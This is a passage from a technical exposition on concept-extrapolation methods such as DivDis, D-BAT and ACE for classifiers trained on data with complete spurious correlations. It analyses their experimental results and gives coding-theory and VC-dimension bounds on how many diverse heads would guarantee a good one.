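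Benoit and colleagues show what happens to the learned rule when the rate is wrong. In their example, the inputs are points in a square. The source points lie in the upper-left quarter, with label 0, and the lower-right quarter, with label 1. The intended rule gives label 1 to everything right of the vertical axis, and the shortcut gives label 1 to everything below the horizontal axis. Both rules fit the source data but conflict in the other two quarters. Each hypothesis is a straight line through the centre, and the first head has already learned the shortcut.

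Their Proposition 1 gives the second head's line:

| Disagreement rate between shortcut and intended rule | DivDis loss | D-BAT loss |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | The intended vertical line | The shortcut with its labels reversed |
| 100% | A diagonal line at 45 degrees | The intended vertical line |

The DivDis loss leads to the diagonal because a second head independent of the shortcut disagrees with it on only half of the target points, while the intended rule disagrees with it on all of them. More generally, if the intended rule disagrees with the shortcut on a share d of the target points, where d is between 50 and 100 per cent, the second head mislabels a share d − ½ of them. At 100 per cent, even the better head is wrong on half of the target points. D-BAT's failure at 50 per cent is more obvious because the reversed shortcut also gets every source point wrong.

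The proof assumes that the heads always make fully confident predictions, and it covers a version of DivDis that trains the second head after the first. Benoit and colleagues also trained the heads jointly on the same task. Joint training found both rules when the rules disagreed on half of the target points, but missed the intended rule when they disagreed on all of them.

They then varied the rate in the digit-and-vehicle images, where the intended concept was the vehicle. Accuracy fell by up to 30 percentage points when the rate moved away from the one that suited the method. Tuning the disagreement term's weight separately for each rate did not solve the problem.

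The effect was much smaller on the celebrity faces. At a disagreement rate of 50 per cent, the sequential version of DivDis scored 86.1 per cent, and at 100 per cent it scored 84.8. Unbalanced labels may be part of the reason, since they can raise the disagreement rate at which the two concepts are independent well above 50 per cent. So a mismatch can cause a drop as large as 30 points, but that isn't typical.

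### Tests of ACE on two concepts

Daniels and colleagues compared ACE, DivDis, D-BAT and ordinary training on six datasets with complete spurious correlations:

- a simple grid of points;
- digits joined to photographs of clothes;
- digits joined to photographs of vehicles;
- Waterbirds-CC;
- the celebrity faces;
- pairs of sentences, where the task is to detect contradictions and the shortcut is to look for negation words.

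They tested disagreement rates of 10, 25, 50, 75 and 100 per cent in the target data, and ran ACE with an assumed bound of either 10 or 50 per cent. They used labelled test data to match each head to a concept, then measured accuracy on both concepts. This tests coverage more directly than measuring accuracy on the intended concept alone.

The results largely followed the theory. ACE with the 10 per cent bound was the best method when the true rate was 10 per cent, but it got worse as the rate increased. With the 50 per cent bound, ACE was the best method at true rates of 50 per cent and above, but did poorly below that. DivDis had its best results at a true rate of 50 per cent, and D-BAT had its best at 100 per cent.

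ACE's decline with the lower bound shows that satisfying the condition is not enough. A bound of 10 per cent is correct when the concepts disagree on everything, but it also allows many wrong pairs of heads that differ on only a tenth of the data. Developers need a bound close to the true rate of disagreement, but they usually don't know that rate in advance.

Daniels and colleagues suggest estimating the rate by training with a range of bounds and keeping the highest one that does not greatly increase the loss on held-out data. The loss indicated the rate very clearly on the artificial images and moderately well on the realistic ones. But this method takes many training runs, and they chose the cut-off for an acceptable increase using information about the true rates and test results. Using separate or combined groups also affected the results significantly, with separate groups working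 better on the three balanced datasets and combined groups on the three unbalanced ones.

They also tested the methods on the original Waterbirds dataset, where the correlation is incomplete because about 5 per cent of the training images show a bird on the "wrong" background. All the heads were trained only on bird labels, although one of them was supposed to learn the background.

| Method | Bird accuracy | Background accuracy | Bird accuracy in the worst group |
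|---|---|---|---|
| ACE, 50% bound | 92.8 | 90.7 | 70.9 |
| DivDis | 91.0 | 72.9 | 67.7 |
| ACE, 10% bound | 88.9 | 74.0 | 53.9 |
| Ordinary training | 84.7 | 63.1 | 51.1 |
| D-BAT | 60.2 | 68.7 | 33.1 |

On birds, the gap between DivDis and ACE with the higher bound is smaller than the variation between DivDis runs. ACE is clearly better on backgrounds, where it leads by almost 18 points. A developer could use either method to get a bird classifier, but only ACE produces a good head for classifying backgrounds.

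All these experiments used two heads and two concepts that the researchers had named in advance. High accuracy on both concepts means the heads covered those two, but the researchers did not test for other rules consistent with the training data, such as one that requires both a waterbird and a water background.

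## What changes when hypotheses are found one at a time?

DivDis and ACE train all their heads together, so each head can change in response to the others. D-BAT trains separate models in sequence. Each new model must fit the source data and disagree with the finished models on the target data, which gives the first model a large influence over the rest.

### How D-BAT adds a model

The first model gets ordinary training and sees no target data. D-BAT then trains a second model to minimise

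average source loss + α × average of A over the target images,

where the developers choose the weight α. With two labels, "happy" and "sad", A is

A = −log [p₁(happy) × p₂(sad) + p₁(sad) × p₂(happy)].

Here p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two models give to each label. The quantity in square brackets is the chance that the models would disagree if each drew a label at random from its own probabilities. Suppose the first model follows the caption and gives a frowning face marked HAPPY a 95 per cent chance of being happy. If the second model gives it 90 per cent, the chance of disagreement is 0.14 and A is about 1.97. If the second model gives it 10 per cent, the chance of disagreement is 0.86 and A is about 0.15.

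*Agree to Disagree* proves that this works in a simple case much like the faces task. Two features both match the label in the source data, and the first model follows one of them. If the features conflict on every target example, a second model achieves the lowest possible loss by following the other feature. In the faces task, the second model would have to classify every frowning face marked HAPPY as sad and every smiling face marked SAD as happy, as the expression rule does.

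On the digit-and-vehicle images, where the vehicle was the intended concept, ordinary training scored 50.0 per cent, no better than chance. The better of two D-BAT models scored 73.3 per cent. Replacing the cars and trucks in the target images with frogs, cats and other things lowered that score to 58.0 per cent, so the result depends heavily on the choice of unlabelled images.

The loss doesn't require training the models in sequence, and the researchers had some success training both at once, but they found joint training unstable. On a simple two-dimensional task, it produced two relatively simple rules, but these were more complex than the ones from sequential training and didn't include the simplest rule. Sequential training always keeps the ordinary model on the list, which is useful because the simplest rule is sometimes the intended one.

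The weight α needed careful tuning. The best values ranged from one millionth to 1, and larger networks generally needed smaller values. According to the researchers, this is because a large network can more easily learn to recognise target images and reverse the first model's answers on them, without using any new feature.

### Why a third model hedges

With only two labels, a third model cannot always disagree with both of the first two. If the caption model calls a face happy and the expression model calls it sad, the third model must agree with one of them.

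*Agree to Disagree* gives the loss for longer sequences in an appendix. For each target image, the algorithm takes the label y that the new model considers most likely and groups all the other labels together as "not y". It then computes

A = −average over earlier models i of log [pᵢ(y) × p(not y) + pᵢ(not y) × p(y)],

where p without a subscript refers to the new model. The printed formula divides the sum by one less than the number of earlier models. That is undefined for the second model, so it is probably a slip, but the divisor only changes the scale of A and not which p minimises it.

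With two labels, "not y" is simply the other label. If the two earlier models are certain and disagree, one term becomes −log(p) and the other −log(1 − p), where p is the third model's probability of "happy". Apart from a constant factor, the third model therefore minimises

−log(p) − log(1 − p).

The derivative is −1/p + 1/(1 − p), which is zero only at p = 1/2. The expression equals 1.39 there, 2.41 at p = 0.9 and 4.62 at p = 0.99, and it grows without limit as p approaches 0 or 1. The third model therefore gets the lowest loss by hedging, giving each label a 50 per cent chance. The answer is the same if the earlier models are each 95 per cent confident instead of certain.

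A model could fit the source data and still hedge, without learning a new feature, by adding the evidence from the caption to the evidence from the expression. It would be confident on every source image, because the two always agree there, and would assign a probability close to 50 per cent whenever they conflict.

The loss also penalises a model that does learn a new hypothesis. Suppose bright backgrounds accompany happy faces in the source data, and a third model follows the background with 99 per cent confidence. On each conflicting face, it agrees with either the caption model or the expression model, so its loss is 4.62, compared with 1.39 for the hedging model.

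But when the first two models agree on a target image, such as a smiling face marked HAPPY, both terms push the third model towards "sad", which is almost certainly wrong. This helps to explain why Benoit and colleagues found no change in D-BAT's best score on Waterbirds-CC when they went from two models to five.

More labels make the problem less severe. With the 65 categories of Office-Home, a third model can choose a category that neither of the first two chose. But each image has only one correct category, so if many models all give different answers, at most one can be right.

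Hedging does help with D-BAT's other purpose, detecting unfamiliar inputs. The researchers trained four models on five categories of photograph and showed them images from other categories. The combined D-BAT models mostly gave their chosen label a probability below 0.7, whereas an ordinary ensemble often gave probabilities above 0.9. But for concept extrapolation, a model that is unsure about every conflicting image adds nothing to coverage.

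### How much depends on the first model

Benoit and colleagues tested the first model's influence by keeping the training data fixed and changing the architecture and the target data. They divided the ten categories of CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs, into two groups of five, and the intended rule was to tell the groups apart. They also took two unintended rules from earlier work. One suited the inductive bias of a multilayer perceptron, a network not designed specifically for images, and the other that of ResNet18, a standard image network. The training set contained only photographs on which all three rules gave the same label.

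They then built two target sets. In each, the intended rule disagreed with one architecture's preferred shortcut on every image and with the other architecture's shortcut on half of the images. The table gives the test accuracy of D-BAT with two models.

| Shortcut that the intended rule always contradicts | Multilayer perceptron | ResNet18 |
|---|---|---|
| The perceptron's | 89.2% | 56.7% |
| ResNet18's | 55.4% | 77.0% |

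Neither architecture is better in general. A developer who chose the perceptron because it did well on the first target set would score close to chance on the second, even though the training data and the intended rule are the same.

The scores are low because D-BAT requires the second model to disagree with the first on every target image. If the first model is wrong on only half of those images, a second model that reverses every answer the first gives is wrong on the other half.

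When Benoit and colleagues moved gradually from one target set to the other, one architecture's accuracy fell steadily to chance as the other architecture's rose. They found a similar pattern with ResNet18 and a vision transformer. They built these datasets to make the effect as clear as possible, so the results show how large the effect can be but not how often it occurs. They tested only D-BAT, because the joint training in DivDis makes such an experiment hard to design.

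A different problem arises when the first model doesn't clearly favor either rule. Daniels and colleagues point out that an ordinary classifier may then draw its boundary through the middle of the conflicting images. For example, the first model might follow whichever sign is more vivid, so that a broad smile outweighs a faint caption and a bold caption outweighs a slight frown. To disagree with it on all of these images, the second model would have to follow the less vivid sign, and neither model would have learned the expression rule or the caption rule.

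Their experiment with the original Waterbirds dataset supports this explanation. With only bird labels, D-BAT's bird accuracy averaged 60.2 per cent and varied widely between runs. When they gave background labels to the model that was supposed to learn the background, bird accuracy rose to 89.6 per cent and the variation nearly disappeared. Daniels and colleagues think this is probably because the first model learned a cleaner version of the background concept, which made disagreeing with it more useful for training the second model.

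Simplicity bias therefore partly helps D-BAT. A strong bias toward the caption makes the first model wrong about expressions, but it also means the model learns the caption rule with little influence from expressions.

### What greedy choice can guarantee

D-BAT is a *greedy* method, meaning that it picks each new model without revising earlier ones. The theorem in *Agree to Disagree* covers only the second model. For longer sequences, two standard results show what greedy choice can achieve under ideal conditions.

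The first concerns *maximum coverage*. Suppose each possible intended hypothesis has a known probability, and a chosen hypothesis covers all those within some small disagreement rate of it. The aim is to choose K hypotheses that together cover as much probability as possible. A greedy method that always adds the hypothesis covering the most new probability will cover at least

1 − (1 − 1/K)^K

of the amount that the best possible set of K would cover. This is 75 per cent for two hypotheses and about 65 per cent for ten, and it never falls below 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent.

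The proof uses the fact that, at any stage, adding all K members of the best set to the greedy set would close the gap in coverage between the two sets. At least one member must therefore close at least 1/K of the gap by itself. The greedy choice covers at least as much new probability as that member, so each step leaves at most 1 − 1/K of the gap.

Trained networks do not meet these conditions. D-BAT has no probabilities for which hypothesis is intended, so it uses disagreement in place of coverage. A model that reverses the caption on photographs from a new camera disagrees maximally with the caption model but covers nothing a developer would want. D-BAT's first model is whichever one ordinary training produces, rather than the one with the greatest coverage. Training may also miss the best next hypothesis. If every step achieves half of the best possible gain, the 63 per cent guarantee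 drops to 39 per cent, and nobody knows what share a real training run achieves.

The other result is about *farthest-first selection*, which is closer to D-BAT's idea of spreading models across the consistent set. It starts with any consistent hypothesis, then at each step adds the one whose nearest chosen neighbour is farthest away. Let r be the largest distance from any consistent hypothesis to its nearest chosen neighbour after K choices. Then r is at most twice the smallest value any set of K hypotheses could achieve.

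The proof uses the K chosen hypotheses and one more that is still at distance r from all of them. These K + 1 hypotheses are all at least r apart, because the method always chose the farthest one available. Any rival set has only K members, so two of the K + 1 must have the same nearest member. If that member were closer than r/2 to both, the two would be less than r apart, which is a contradiction. The argument works for disagreement rates because if two hypotheses differ on an image, any third must differ from at least one of them there.

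If the caption and expression models disagree on every target image, farthest-first selection would choose a third model that confidently agrees with each of them on half of the images. D-BAT would make the third model hedge instead, because its loss penalises agreement on each image, whereas farthest-first selection uses the disagreement rate over the whole target set. A background rule could agree with each model on half of the images, but a rule that followed the caption on a random half would be just as far from both models, so farthest-first selection would not favour the background rule.

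The guarantee also requires each step to find the farthest hypothesis among those that fit the source data. D-BAT instead searches by gradient descent, and its loss allows a model to make some source errors in exchange for more disagreement. If each step finds a hypothesis at least half as far away as the farthest one, the factor of two becomes four. Nobody can check that condition for a neural network without knowing the farthest hypothesis.

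Even an exact search would guarantee little when the consistent set is very large. If a network can give the target images any combination of labels, even the best pair of hypotheses leaves some labelling that disagrees with both on about half the images. Twice that is all of the images, so the guarantee rules nothing out. The guarantee concerns the worst case over every consistent hypothesis, while a developer cares about one in particular, so the choice of first hypothesis can make no difference to the guarantee but a large difference in Benoit and colleagues' experiment.

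With an exact search, farthest-first selection would provide a sensible stopping rule. If the next hypothesis is only 2 per cent away from one already chosen, every consistent hypothesis is within 2 per cent of the set, including the intended one. *Agree to Disagree* uses similar reasoning to treat the disagreement between its two models as an estimate of the first model's error on the target data. But a training run that fails to find a distant hypothesis does not prove that none exists. In practice, D-BAT uses a number of models chosen in advance.

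### Comparing features or weights instead of labels

Other methods look for differences in how models work, without using target labels to measure disagreement. *Evading the Simplicity Bias* (Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues, 2021) compares the features that models respond to, and *Predicting is not Understanding* refines this approach. *Ridge Rider* (Parker-Holder, Metz and colleagues, 2020) searches for different routes through the space of a network's weights.

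| Method | Order | What must differ | When to stop adding models |
|---|---|---|---|
| D-BAT | One at a time | Labels on target images | At a number chosen in advance |
| Teney and colleagues | All together | Response to small changes in source images | At a number chosen in advance |
| *Predicting is not Understanding* | All together | Response to realistic changes in source images | At the estimated dimension of the data |
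| Ridge Rider | Branch by branch | Direction taken through the weights | When no direction curves downwards, or the budget runs out |

Teney and colleagues use *input gradients*, which measure how a model's output changes when each part of its input changes slightly. A caption model's gradient is large around the lettering, and an expression model's is large around the mouth. The loss penalises each pair of models when their gradients point in similar directions on the source images. All the models give the same labels on these images, but their predictions should differ more as images become less like the source data.

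The gradient penalty was tested on collages of four small images: a digit, a house number, an item of clothing and a vehicle. Any one of the four was enough to determine the label. Thirty-two ordinary models all used the digit and scored about 50 per cent when only another part was informative. Among 32 models trained with the penalty, the best for each part scored 95.6 per cent on digits, 81.8 on house numbers, 69.2 on clothing and 61.1 on vehicles. Training on one informative part at a time gave upper limits of 99.7, 89.7, 77.4 and 68.7 per cent, in the same order.

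Teney and colleagues do not guarantee that their set will include a good model. They warn that too few models may leave intended and unintended features mixed in one model, while too many may split a good rule among several. *Agree to Disagree* reports that the penalty worked poorly with only two heads on images made of two digits, probably because networks can have very different gradients while using the same information.

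*Predicting is not Understanding* tries to prevent this by making models respond only to changes that occur in realistic images. Natural images vary in far fewer ways than their pixels could, and the paper sets the number of models to an estimate of how many of those ways are independent, about 24 for the collages and 12 for a set of tumour images. It uses this number because a space of 24 dimensions has room for at most 24 directions at right angles to one another. On the collages, as few as four models found all four parts, and the method broke down above 24.

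This is the most principled stopping rule of the four, but it counts directions, not rules. A space with only two features, expression and caption, has room for only two directions at right angles, but four rules fit the source data. The strict rule requires both signs, so it depends on both features and has no direction of its own. The researchers merge models afterwards by training a new one on the parts of the image that either of two models used. They repeat this while accuracy on labelled images from outside the source distribution keeps rising, usually for two or three rounds. But when a new model is trained on both the expression and the caption, the original ambiguity about how to combine them remains.

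Ridge Rider starts from a *saddle point*, a setting of the weights where the loss is level but curves downwards in some directions. Ordinary gradient descent from such a point turns towards the direction in which the loss curves down most steeply. Ridge Rider follows several of these directions separately, updating each one as the curvature changes. It leaves a direction when, for example, the loss stops falling, and then branches again. A branch ends when the loss no longer curves downwards in any direction.

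On small decision problems with several rewarding solutions, Ridge Rider often found more than 90 per cent of them, while gradient descent found at most half. Even on these small problems, Parker-Holder and colleagues followed only the six most strongly curved directions at each branching point and limited the search to 100,000 steps. A large network has too many directions to follow them all, and the researchers say harder problems will need better ways to compute the directions and handle noise.

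An extended version of Ridge Rider scored 58.4 per cent on coloured digits, where colour was a useful shortcut in training but usually indicated the wrong label in the test. Ordinary training scored 17.8 per cent, and the best possible score was 75 per cent. The extended version needed two labelled training sets in which colour predicted the label to different degrees, and it looked for directions common to both. When the spurious correlation is complete, no such difference exists. Ridge Rider also does not compare its solutions on target images, so two branches can end with very different weights and still assign the same labels to the target images.

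## How many heads would guarantee a good one?

Choosing heads by how differently they label the target images avoids duplicates. But a set of heads can have the most diversity that the training loss rewards and still contain no head that does better than guessing.

Benoit and colleagues proved this for tasks with two labels. Take m target examples and a model class that can express every labelling of them. Their Proposition 2 states that, whatever the intended hypothesis is, there is a set of 2m − 1 hypotheses such that

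- any two of them disagree on at least half of the target examples;
- none of them labels more than half of the target examples correctly.

With 100 target images, a developer could therefore have 199 diverse heads, none of which is more accurate than chance on them. All 199 could also fit the source data perfectly, because a class this flexible can combine the correct source labels with any labelling of the target images.

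### The proof, with four images

The proof comes from coding theory, which studies how to send messages so that the receiver can correct errors. A *code* is a set of words of equal length, and the distance between two words is the number of positions where they differ. *Essential Coding Theory* (Guruswami, Rudra and Sudan, 2019) defines the *relative* distance as that number divided by the length. If each word lists the labels that one hypothesis gives to the target examples, the relative distance between two words is the disagreement rate between their hypotheses.

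The argument has three steps:

1. Start with the *Hadamard code*, which has 2m words of length m, any two of which differ in at least m/2 positions.
2. Compare the first word with the intended labelling, and note the positions where they differ. Flip those positions in every word of the code. This turns the first word into the intended labelling. It doesn't change any distances, because two words that agreed at a position still agree after both have flipped there.
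3. Remove the intended labelling. Each of the other 2m − 1 words differs from it in at least m/2 positions, so each is wrong on at least half of the examples.

For m = 4, the code has eight codewords. If only the first of four target faces is happy, the intended labelling is 1000, where 1 means happy and 0 means sad. This differs from the first codeword, 0000, only in the first position, so the proof flips the first position in every codeword.

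| Codeword | After flipping the first position | Faces labelled correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0000 | 1000 | 4 (the intended labelling, removed) |
| 0101 | 1101 | 2 |
| 0011 | 1011 | 2 |
| 0110 | 1110 | 2 |
| 1111 | 0111 | 0 |
| 1010 | 0010 | 2 |
| 1100 | 0100 | 2 |
| 1001 | 0001 | 2 |

The seven remaining heads outnumber the images. Any two of them disagree on at least two faces, and the best of them gets two faces right.

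### A missing condition on m

The proof in the appendix of Benoit and colleagues needs a condition on m that it doesn't state. The words of a Hadamard code are the rows of a *Hadamard matrix* and their opposites. A Hadamard matrix is a square table of +1s and −1s in which any two rows agree in exactly half of the positions. *Recent progress in the construction of Hadamard matrices* (Egan, Kotsireas and colleagues, 2026) explains that these matrices can exist only for sizes 1, 2 and multiples of four. Sylvester's construction gives one for every power of two. Mathematicians conjecture that there is one for every multiple of four, and since August 2026 they have known one for every such size below 2,000. The smallest unsettled size is 2,396.

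For other values of m, the proposition is false as written. With three target images, it implies that there are five hypotheses that differ pairwise on at least two images, but at most four labellings can do that. *An Explication of Optimal Equidistant Codes* (2026) gives the general limit. If any two labellings differ in at least d positions, and d is more than m/2, there are at most 2d/(2d − m) of them. For an odd m, d must be at least (m + 1)/2, so the limit is m + 1 labellings instead of 2m.

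The missing condition makes almost no difference to the conclusion, because a developer with 1,003 target images can set three aside and apply the proposition to the other 1,000.

Benoit and colleagues also prove a version for q labels, where chance accuracy is 1/q. For m target examples, it gives qm − 1 hypotheses. Any two of them agree on at most 1/q of the examples, and none is right on more than 1/q. With three labels and nine target examples, that is 26 heads that do no better than chance. This version requires q to be prime and m to be a power of q. It doesn't cover Office-Home, which has 65 labels, because 65 isn't prime, but there is no indication that diverse heads are any safer there.

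### Why 2m is the limit

A code designer only has to keep the words far apart for the receiver to recover the right one, because the sender transmits only words that belong to the code. The developer's problem is different because the intended labelling may not be in the set of heads, and keeping the heads far apart does not help bring one of them close to it.

There is also a limit to how many heads can stay so far apart. According to the *Plotkin bound*, at most 2m labellings can differ pairwise on at least half of m examples. Sudan and Sidiropoulos (2004), in *Essential Coding Theory*, a set of lecture notes with the same title as the textbook, give a geometric proof:

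1. Write +1 for happy and −1 for sad, so that each labelling is an arrow in m-dimensional space. If two labellings differ on at least half of the examples, their arrows are at least 90 degrees apart.
2. Suppose there are more than 2m such arrows. Choose a flat surface through the origin that touches none of them. At least m + 1 arrows must lie on one side of it.
3. In m dimensions, m + 1 arrows cannot all be independent, so some weighted sum of them is zero. Moving the negative weights to the other side of the equation gives two separate groups of arrows, with positive weights, that add up to the same total z.
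4. The squared length of z is a weighted sum of products between arrows in different groups. None of these products is positive, because the arrows are at least 90 degrees apart, so z must be zero. But all the arrows point to the same side of the surface, and a positively weighted sum of them can't be zero. This is a contradiction.

Proposition 2 therefore uses as many heads as possible, because its 2m − 1 heads and the intended labelling together reach the limit of 2m. If a developer had 2m heads that differed pairwise on at least half of the examples, at least one would have to beat chance. Otherwise the intended labelling would also differ from every head on at least half of the examples, making 2m + 1 labellings, one more than the limit allows.

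But it might not beat chance by much. In the arrow picture, the m rows of a Hadamard matrix are all at right angles. Multiply the intended labelling by each row, image by image, and add up the results. Each total is the number of agreements minus the number of disagreements, and by Pythagoras's theorem the squares of the m totals add up to m². At least one square is therefore m or more, which means that some row, or its opposite, agrees with the intended labelling on at least

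½ + 1/(2√m)

of the examples. For 100 images and the full set of 200 heads, this guarantees an accuracy of 55 per cent. For 10,000 images and 20,000 heads, it guarantees 50.5 per cent.

Changing how much the heads must disagree does not make the approach work. If any two heads must differ on at least 60 per cent of the examples, the formula 2d/(2d − m) allows at most six heads, however many target images there are. If they need to differ on only 45 per cent, a developer with 10,000 target images could choose more than 10^21 labellings one after another, each differing from all the earlier ones on at least 45 per cent of the images. Flipping labels as in the proof then turns one of these into the intended labelling, and each of the others has an accuracy of at most 55 per cent.

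### How many heads would cover every labelling?

To guarantee a good head by numbers alone, the developer needs a set in which every possible labelling is within some error ε of at least one head. Here there is a simple lower limit. A head covers all the labellings that differ from its own on at most εm examples, and the number of these is

V = the sum of C(m, i) for i from 0 to εm.

There are 2^m labellings altogether, so full coverage takes at least 2^m/V heads. When ε is at most one half, V is no more than 2^(mH(ε)), where

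H(ε) = −ε log₂ ε − (1 − ε) log₂(1 − ε)

is the *binary entropy*, the average information in bits from learning the result of a coin that lands heads with probability ε. The number of heads is therefore at least

2^(m(1 − H(ε))).

For 100 images and an error of 10 per cent, H is 0.469 and the formula gives about 10^16. The table uses the exact value of V, which gives a slightly higher limit.

| Errors allowed in 100 images | Heads needed to cover every labelling (at least) |
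|---|---|
| 50 | 2 |
| 40 | 36 |
| 30 | about 25,000 |
| 20 | 1.8 × 10^9 |
| 10 | 6.5 × 10^16 |

Two heads are enough for the first row because, if they always give opposite labels, at least one of them is right at least half the time. The number in the last row is also close to what is needed, since about 70 times as many heads, with labels chosen at random, would be enough to cover every possible labelling. With 1,000 images instead of 100, the minimum for a 10 per cent error rises to about 10^160.

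The most widely spread set of labellings for 100 images has 200 members, but a set that covers every labelling to within 10 per cent must have at least 6.5 × 10^16. Together, the 200 heads come within 10 per cent of at most three in every 10^15 labellings.

Even if someone could train the larger set, doing so would have little point, because picking a good head from it could take 56 yes-or-no answers, more than half the work of labelling all 100 images by hand.

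Exact farthest-first selection gives heads that are both spread out and cover the hypotheses, provided the developer keeps adding heads until every remaining hypothesis is close to one of them. The error it guarantees is then about as large as the spacing between heads. If the heads differ on half of the target set, the guarantee is an error of at most about one half, which is chance. To guarantee an error of at most 10 per cent, the developer has to accept heads that differ on little more than 10 per cent of the images, and needs a great many of them.

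This result is a problem for methods that reward large disagreements, such as DivDis and D-BAT. Two heads that disagree on 12 per cent of the images could both be necessary for good coverage, but these methods would normally treat such a pair as a failure.

### Parities satisfy DivDis as well as real features do

DivDis's mutual information term penalises a head that reverses another, so it would penalise the Hadamard code in Proposition 2, which contains the opposite of every word. But there are also large sets of useless heads with no opposites, even when the rules depend only on a few meaningful features.

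Suppose n features all match the label on every source image but vary independently in the target images, where each is present half the time. A *parity* rule picks some of the features and calls a face happy if an odd number of them are present. If it picks an odd number of features, the rule fits the source data, because a happy source face has all of them and a sad one has none. There are 2^(n − 1) parity rules that pick an odd number of features, and n of them pick just one. For n = 3, the only other one is the earlier rule that counted the signs of happiness among expression, caption and background.

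| Features | Rules that follow one feature | All odd parities |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 4 |
| 5 | 5 | 16 |
| 10 | 10 | 512 |
| 20 | 20 | 524,288 |

Any two of these rules are independent on the target data. They disagree when an odd number of the features that only one of them uses are present, which happens exactly half the time, whatever label the first rule gives. Each rule also labels half of the target faces happy, so it satisfies the label-proportion term.

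As a result, every set of odd parities has the lowest possible DivDis loss. If the intended rule is "go by expression" and there are ten features, a developer could train 511 heads, one for each of the other odd parities. Every pair of heads would have zero mutual information, and every head would be right on exactly half of the target images. The pair "expression, caption" has the same loss as a pair of nine-feature parities.

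This restates Proposition 2 in terms of features. If the target set contains each of the 2^n feature patterns once, the parity rules and their opposites are the codewords of Sylvester's Hadamard code. The source data rule out three-quarters of them and leave the odd parities.

A penalty on all the heads together, instead of on pairs, would not fix the problem. The caption rule, the expression rule and the three-feature parity are jointly independent, because all eight combinations of their answers are equally common. Gradient descent has difficulty learning parities of many features, and a preference for sparse hypotheses would favour the single features, but neither is part of the disagreement penalty.

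### Guarantees for restricted classes

A reasonable number of heads can guarantee a good one if the model class is much less flexible. Suppose the class contains only rules that call a face happy when its smile is wider than some cut-off. The source photographs show broad smiles and deep frowns, while the target photographs show everything in between. Every cut-off in the gap fits the source data, so there could be as many consistent hypotheses as there are distinguishable smiles. But suppose five heads have cut-offs at the 10th, 30th, 50th, 70th and 90th percentiles of the target faces. Wherever the correct cut-off is in the gap, at most 10 per cent of the target faces lie between it and the nearest head's cut-off. At least one of the five heads is therefore at least 90 per cent accurate, however many target images there are.

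The general version depends on d, the VC dimension of the class. For the smile cut-offs, d is 1. They can give a single face either label, but they can't label two faces in every way, because no cut-off labels the face with the narrower smile happy and the other sad.

By Sauer's lemma, which gave the earlier limit of 166,751 labellings for 100 points when d is 3, such a class can give m examples at most

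C(m, 0) + C(m, 1) + … + C(m, d)

different labellings. For a fixed d, this grows like m^d, which is far slower than 2^m. A developer could in principle have one head for each labelling and be certain of a perfect one. But the number still increases with the size of the target set. When d is 3, it reaches about 167 million for 1,000 images.

Allowing a small error removes m from the limit. In 1995, David Haussler proved a *packing lemma*, which limits how many hypotheses from the class can be more than ε apart. *On weak ε-nets and the Radon number* (2017) states it in the form that matters here. At most

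(4e²/ε)^d

heads are enough to bring every hypothesis in the class within ε of one of them, where e is about 2.718. This holds for any distribution of target examples.

Haussler's own proof is difficult, but the same source gives a short argument for a weaker limit:

1. Take K hypotheses from the class, any two of which differ on more than a share ε of the target examples.
2. Draw k target examples at random. The chance that two particular hypotheses agree on all of them is less than (1 − ε)^k. If k is at least 2 ln(K)/ε, this is so small that, even after adding up the chances for every pair, some sample of size k must tell all K hypotheses apart.
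3. On that sample, the K hypotheses give K different labellings. By Sauer's lemma, K is therefore at most about (ek/d)^d.
4. The k required in the second step grows only with the logarithm of K. If K were very large, the limit in the third step would be smaller than K, which is impossible. The largest possible K depends on ε and d, but not on the number of target images.

A developer who keeps adding heads more than ε apart must therefore run out of hypotheses to add, and every hypothesis in the class is then within ε of a head. The argument also works if the developer considers only the hypotheses that fit the source data, because removing hypotheses cannot increase the VC dimension.

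*Small classes have linear neighbourhood complexity* (2026) gives a sharper form of the lemma. If the target set has at least 4d/ε examples, rounded up, the number of hypotheses more than ε apart is at most twice the number of ways that the class can label that many examples. Combining this with Sauer's lemma gives the following limits for an error of 10 per cent.

| VC dimension | Examples in the formula | Heads that are certainly enough |
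|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 82 |
| 2 | 80 | 6,482 |
| 3 | 120 | 576,202 |
| 10 | 400 | about 5 × 10^19 |

These numbers are larger than necessary. The smile cut-offs need five heads, but the table gives 82. For d = 3, the formula (4e²/ε)^d gives about 26 million, 45 times the figure in the table. *Convex Set Disjointness, Distributed Learning of Halfspaces, and LP Feasibility* (2019) summarises Haussler's result as a cover of size "roughly" (1/ε)^d, which would be 1,000 here.

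But no better proof could remove the exponential growth in d for every class. Suppose there are d equally common kinds of target image, and a class can label each kind either way but can't separate images of the same kind. The class has VC dimension d, and the earlier counting argument applies with d in place of m. For d = 100 and an error of 10 per cent, the developer again needs more than 10^16 heads, even if the millions of images in the target set are of only 100 kinds.

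Actual heads have a high VC dimension. In DivDis, each head is a linear classifier on features from the shared body. ResNet50, one of the standard image networks that Benoit and colleagues used, produces 2,048 features. Even with the body frozen, linear classifiers on these features have a VC dimension of 2,049. For a typical target set of 100 images, such heads could produce any labelling, so the restriction would not reduce the count of 10^16. Training usually changes the body too, which makes the class even more flexible. Aaronson and colleagues note that the VC dimension of modern networks is typically far too large for the standard theorems to explain even their success on familiar data.

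A developer could bring d down to two or three by giving the heads only a couple of features. That makes a guarantee practical, but it covers only the hypotheses in the restricted class. For instance, the five smile cut-offs wouldn't help someone who wanted a text reader, because no rule in that class uses the caption.

### Trained heads are not random codewords

Proposition 2 shows that a useless diverse set exists, but not that training would find one. Most of the labellings in these counts look like noise, and networks don't usually label new images that way.

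Benoit and colleagues tested this with an *agreement score*. They trained two new networks on a hypothesis's labels, from different random starting points, and measured how often the networks agreed on unseen images. A high score means that the labels follow a pattern that this type of network learns readily. For comparison, they scored the intended labels and a "random" hypothesis that was correct on the source data but labelled the target data by chance. They ran the test on CIFAR-10, whose small photographs were again divided into two groups of five categories, and on Waterbirds. None of the networks had been pretrained.

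| Hypothesis | Agreement score, CIFAR-10 | Accuracy, CIFAR-10 | Agreement score, Waterbirds | Worst-group accuracy, Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 0.83 | 100% | 0.84 | 100% |
| Random on target data | 0.63 | 50% | 0.55 | 50% |
| Found by D-BAT | 0.82 | 60.1% | 0.89 | 25.3% |
| Found by DivDis | 0.81 | 57.3% | 0.91 | 28.9% |

The learned hypotheses score about as high as the intended one and well above the random one, which makes them very unlike the labellings in a typical Hadamard code. Benoit and colleagues point out that the pressure to disagree could have pushed the heads towards arbitrary labels instead. The worst cases are therefore a poor description of what these methods learn.

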